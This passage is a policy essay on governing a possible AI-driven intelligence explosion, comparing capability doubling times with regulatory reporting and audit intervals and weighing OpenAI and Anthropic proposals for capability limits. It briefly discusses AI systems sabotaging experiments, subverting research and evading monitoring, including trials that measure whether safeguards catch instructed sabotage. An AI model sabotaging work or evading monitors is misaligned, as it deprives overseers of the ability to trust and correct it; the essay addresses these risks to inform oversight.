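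The need for preparation also varies by type of threat. AI could speed up both attack and defence in cybersecurity, because both are largely digital. In biology, AI might help design a virus and a vaccine equally quickly, but the virus spreads by itself while people have to manufacture the vaccine and give it to one person at a time. Defences that depend on factories need the longest head start, even if a takeoff happens entirely in software.

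Governments would have more warning if acceleration required several loops, because AI-designed chips take a year or more to arrive in quantity and outsiders can see new factories going up. In Davidson and colleagues' six-year simulation, keeping AI out of hardware research would lower the sum in their condition from 1.33 to 1.08, which is still above the threshold but close enough that an explosion might take decades. Restricting automated chip research could therefore matter a great deal if several loops are needed, but it would do almost nothing to stop runaway software progress.

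### How much changes between reviews

Regulators see AI development at intervals, through reports and audits. If capability doubles at a steady rate, it multiplies between two reviews by

2^(interval ÷ doubling time)

The table uses doubling times of one month and 3.5 months. One month is roughly the pace in the capped model while headroom lasts, and 3.5 months is the pace once hardware has become the limit. The slower pace is close to the recent tenfold yearly growth in effective compute.

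| Interval | Growth if capability doubles every 3.5 months | Growth if it doubles every month |
|---|---|---|
| 72 hours | 2% | 7% |
| 15 days | 10% | 41% |
| 3 months | 81% | 8-fold |
| 1 year | 11-fold | 4,096-fold |

American state laws fall at both ends of this range. California's SB 53 requires large developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and New York's RAISE Act will require reports within 72 hours from January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

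The reporting deadlines are short enough even for one-month doublings. But they apply after an incident, and very fast improvement in a company's models is not by itself an incident. Chan, Winter and colleagues find that current reporting rules, including the California and New York laws, either cover AI research inside companies poorly or do not specify which indicators to report. A regulator could therefore hear about a minor accident within three days but not learn of a takeoff until much later.

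The annual audit can examine a company in general, but it is infrequent. With one-month doublings, systems would advance as much between audits as they would in three and a half years at the recent pace. The timing could also be bad, because the Illinois audits begin in 2028, and Chan, Winter and colleagues cite tentative extrapolations in which AI can complete months-long AI research projects by the middle of that year.

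No fixed interval between audits works well if each doubling takes less time than the last. In the earlier example with r at 1.2 and a first doubling of three months, software doubles 5.3 times in the first year and 5.5 times in the next six months. An auditor who switched from yearly to half-yearly visits after the first year would still miss slightly more growth between visits than before.

If development cycles have a minimum length, regulators could review each new generation of AI before the company uses it to build the next. That would mean four reviews a year with a three-month cycle and 52 with a one-week cycle. At the faster pace, governments would need inspectors permanently based at the companies, an arrangement that Chan, Winter and colleagues compare to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's.

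Even when inspections are frequent, acting on what they find takes time. If capability doubles every month and an inspector's warning takes two months to produce an order, capability will have quadrupled by the time the order arrives. Requiring the company to wait for approval before continuing prevents that growth during the decision, but the company then bears the cost of the delay.

### Whether a threshold gives warning

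A rule that takes effect at a certain speed of progress may come into force after the danger has begun, because in Burtsev's model self-amplification can start before anyone sees an acceleration. When the reproduction number, R, is just above 1, improvements amplify very slowly. If R is 1.1, the development cycle takes six months, and progress over one cycle makes further research 2.7 times as hard, then an extra gain takes about seven years to double. A chart of capability would look much the same as when R was 0.9.

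Such a rule can also give a false alarm, because more staff and more chips can make progress fast enough to trigger it while R stays below 1. Burtsev therefore recommends estimating the strength of feedback and the growing difficulty of research over successive cycles, rather than relying on the slope of a benchmark chart.

Ord adds that these loops are extremely sensitive near the borderline, where measurements of intelligence are too rough to show which side a company is on. He still counts a measured elasticity above 1 as evidence for an explosion, but he would also look at how the elasticity has been changing and how far the generation time could fall.

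He considers several restrictions that would not require proof that an explosion had begun. They include monitoring, meaningful human control, monthly speed limits on capability, compulsory pauses at set levels and bans on certain kinds of self-improvement. A speed limit of 22% a month, for instance, would hold growth to one doubling every 3.5 months. It would work equally well against a self-amplifying loop and a company that had bought a lot of chips, as long as regulators could measure capability monthly.

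Ord supports such limits because fast progress could speed up the creation of risks more than the work of reducing them. He also argues that larger jumps between releases would give society no chance to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful systems, and that one misaligned AI could corrupt every system built after it.

### What companies could report

Ord suggests that governments require companies to report generation times, particularly the time needed for the main training run and for the reinforcement learning that follows it. This is unusually practical because a company knows how long these take, whereas its capability scores depend on the choice of tests. Regulators could also use the figures to decide how often to check. They would still need a measure of capability, because generation times don't show how much each generation improves.

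*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures of how far AI has taken over research and how this affects human control. Its central concept is the oversight gap, the difference between how much oversight the research process needs and how much it gets. Automation could narrow the gap, because AI agents leave detailed logs and companies can monitor the agents continuously. It could also widen the gap, because AI produces more work to check and people may lose the detailed knowledge they need to find mistakes.

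Suppose staff can check a fixed amount of AI research each month, and that at first this covers everything. If AI's output doubles every month, they can check half of it after one month and less than 2% after six. AI systems that help with checking might keep up, but oversight would then depend on how reliable those systems are.

Some of the proposed measures give earlier warning than others:

- Tests on AI research tasks can show what a model could automate before a company relies on it for that work.
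- In a controlled trial, testers tell an AI to sabotage experiments and record how often the company's safeguards catch it. This measures the safeguards, but not how often an AI would attempt sabotage without instructions.
- Companies can record which actions AI may take without human approval, and how far they rely on it for major decisions such as starting a training run.
- Later reviews can count the defects in AI-written code and analyses under different levels of supervision. They measure the gap most directly, but only after the work is done, and they take the most effort.

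No single measure is enough. Chan, Padarath and colleagues would worry most if companies used AI for more high-stakes decisions while defects in its work were rising. They suggest that governments collect the most sensitive figures confidentially, perhaps as industry totals. Good candidates are AI's role in high-stakes decisions, attempts by AI to subvert research, how computing power is divided between activities, and computing's share of research spending. Industry totals would protect trade secrets but could hide a takeoff at one company.

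Some voluntary reporting has begun. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers AI's share of research, the oversight of AI agents and the use of computing power. The company also plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to what its own risk assessment teams have. But access does not guarantee publication, and a government that relied on the redacted version of METR's assessment could not check its conclusions.

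### The OpenAI and Anthropic proposals

A limit based on capability takes effect sooner when progress is faster, so it avoids the problem of fixed intervals. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, proposes limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit.

The limits would change over time, and could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). OpenAI argues that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding. Downes (2026), a sceptical reader, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That criticism has some force as long as nobody has said what counts as adequate safeguards or who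 would judge them.

Earlier in November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested setting limits based on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Each company would promise not to go below an agreed loss until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a certain milestone. This helps with timing because engineers can watch the loss fall during training, before anyone uses the finished model.

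In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic on 4 December by publishing the company's own loss curve and offering to work on shared measures. He agrees that companies must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight, and considers loss an excellent research tool. But he thinks using it as a limit has serious drawbacks, the first being that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later training stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code.

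Figures for four OpenAI models in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the reply, illustrate this. GPT-4o and o1 have about the same loss, 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. o3 scores 149 with a loss of 0.902, while GPT-4.5 scores only 137 with a much lower loss of 0.876. A rule blocking models with a loss below 0.89 would therefore have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model.

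Kaplan also objects that companies could shift the measured loss by changing how they set up training or format the test. His last objection is that a limit on loss would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which may be the more dangerous way to gain capability. He would combine several measures, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research.

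His objection to using loss alone is convincing, because the examples come from models that companies have already built. A combination of measures would be harder to game, but companies would have to agree on what to do when the measures conflict. Some measures would be available only after training, when the company already has the model. Loss could still serve as an early warning during training, and tests of the finished model could determine whether the company may use it for further research.

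The two companies' positions are closer than the argument over loss suggests. Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark co-wrote *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, which lists limits on how much capability may increase in a given period as an option for governments. How to measure the increase and how to make everyone comply remain open questions.

### The case against early limits

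The models that support early action are uncertain. Plausible values of r lie on both sides of 1, and the headroom could be small or enormous. If software progress would have slowed on its own, a strict early limit would delay useful technology for little gain in safety. But even if r is below 1, the first year could still be dangerous, because a large initial jump in research speed could bring years of progress in that time. The uncertainty therefore weakens the case for any particular limit more than the case for being ready to impose one.

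Delay has drawbacks. OpenAI says AI is already speeding up scientific discovery, helping to find treatments for diseases and strengthening cyber defence. The September paper calls for urgent preparation but also tells policymakers to weigh the loss of such benefits. AI might also become superhuman in a few fields long before it does so generally, which would give society more time to respond. Automation could also speed up safety research, and a limit on all automated research would slow that work.

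The power to stop research can also be abused. Chan, Winter and colleagues warn that badly designed rules could let a government slow every company except one it favoured. The risk is especially high with an emergency power, because officials would use it quickly and on evidence that few outsiders could check.

The hardest practical objection to a pause is that rivals may not join it. OpenAI expects models from around the world, including open ones that anyone can download, to come closer to today's frontier. The September paper cites an estimate that open models trail the best closed ones by four months. If the leading companies paused for four months and everyone else kept their current pace, open models would catch up. The developers who then took the lead might have weaker safeguards.

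A faster takeoff makes pausing safer for the leader but less attractive. If capability doubles every 3.5 months, a four-month lead gives a 2.2-fold advantage. If it doubles every month, the same lead gives a 16-fold advantage, and the leader could give up a month of its lead and still be eight times ahead. But the leader would also have more reason to keep such a large advantage, and a rival would have more reason to fear it. Chan, Winter and colleagues therefore want countries to develop ways of verifying a joint slowdown before they need one.

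Most of these objections apply to a chip freeze but not to verification research, standard reporting or emergency plans, because these can begin without slowing AI development. In the capped model, a freeze has to begin before automation to remove much of the headroom, so a government would have to accept its drawbacks before it had good evidence that a takeoff was coming.
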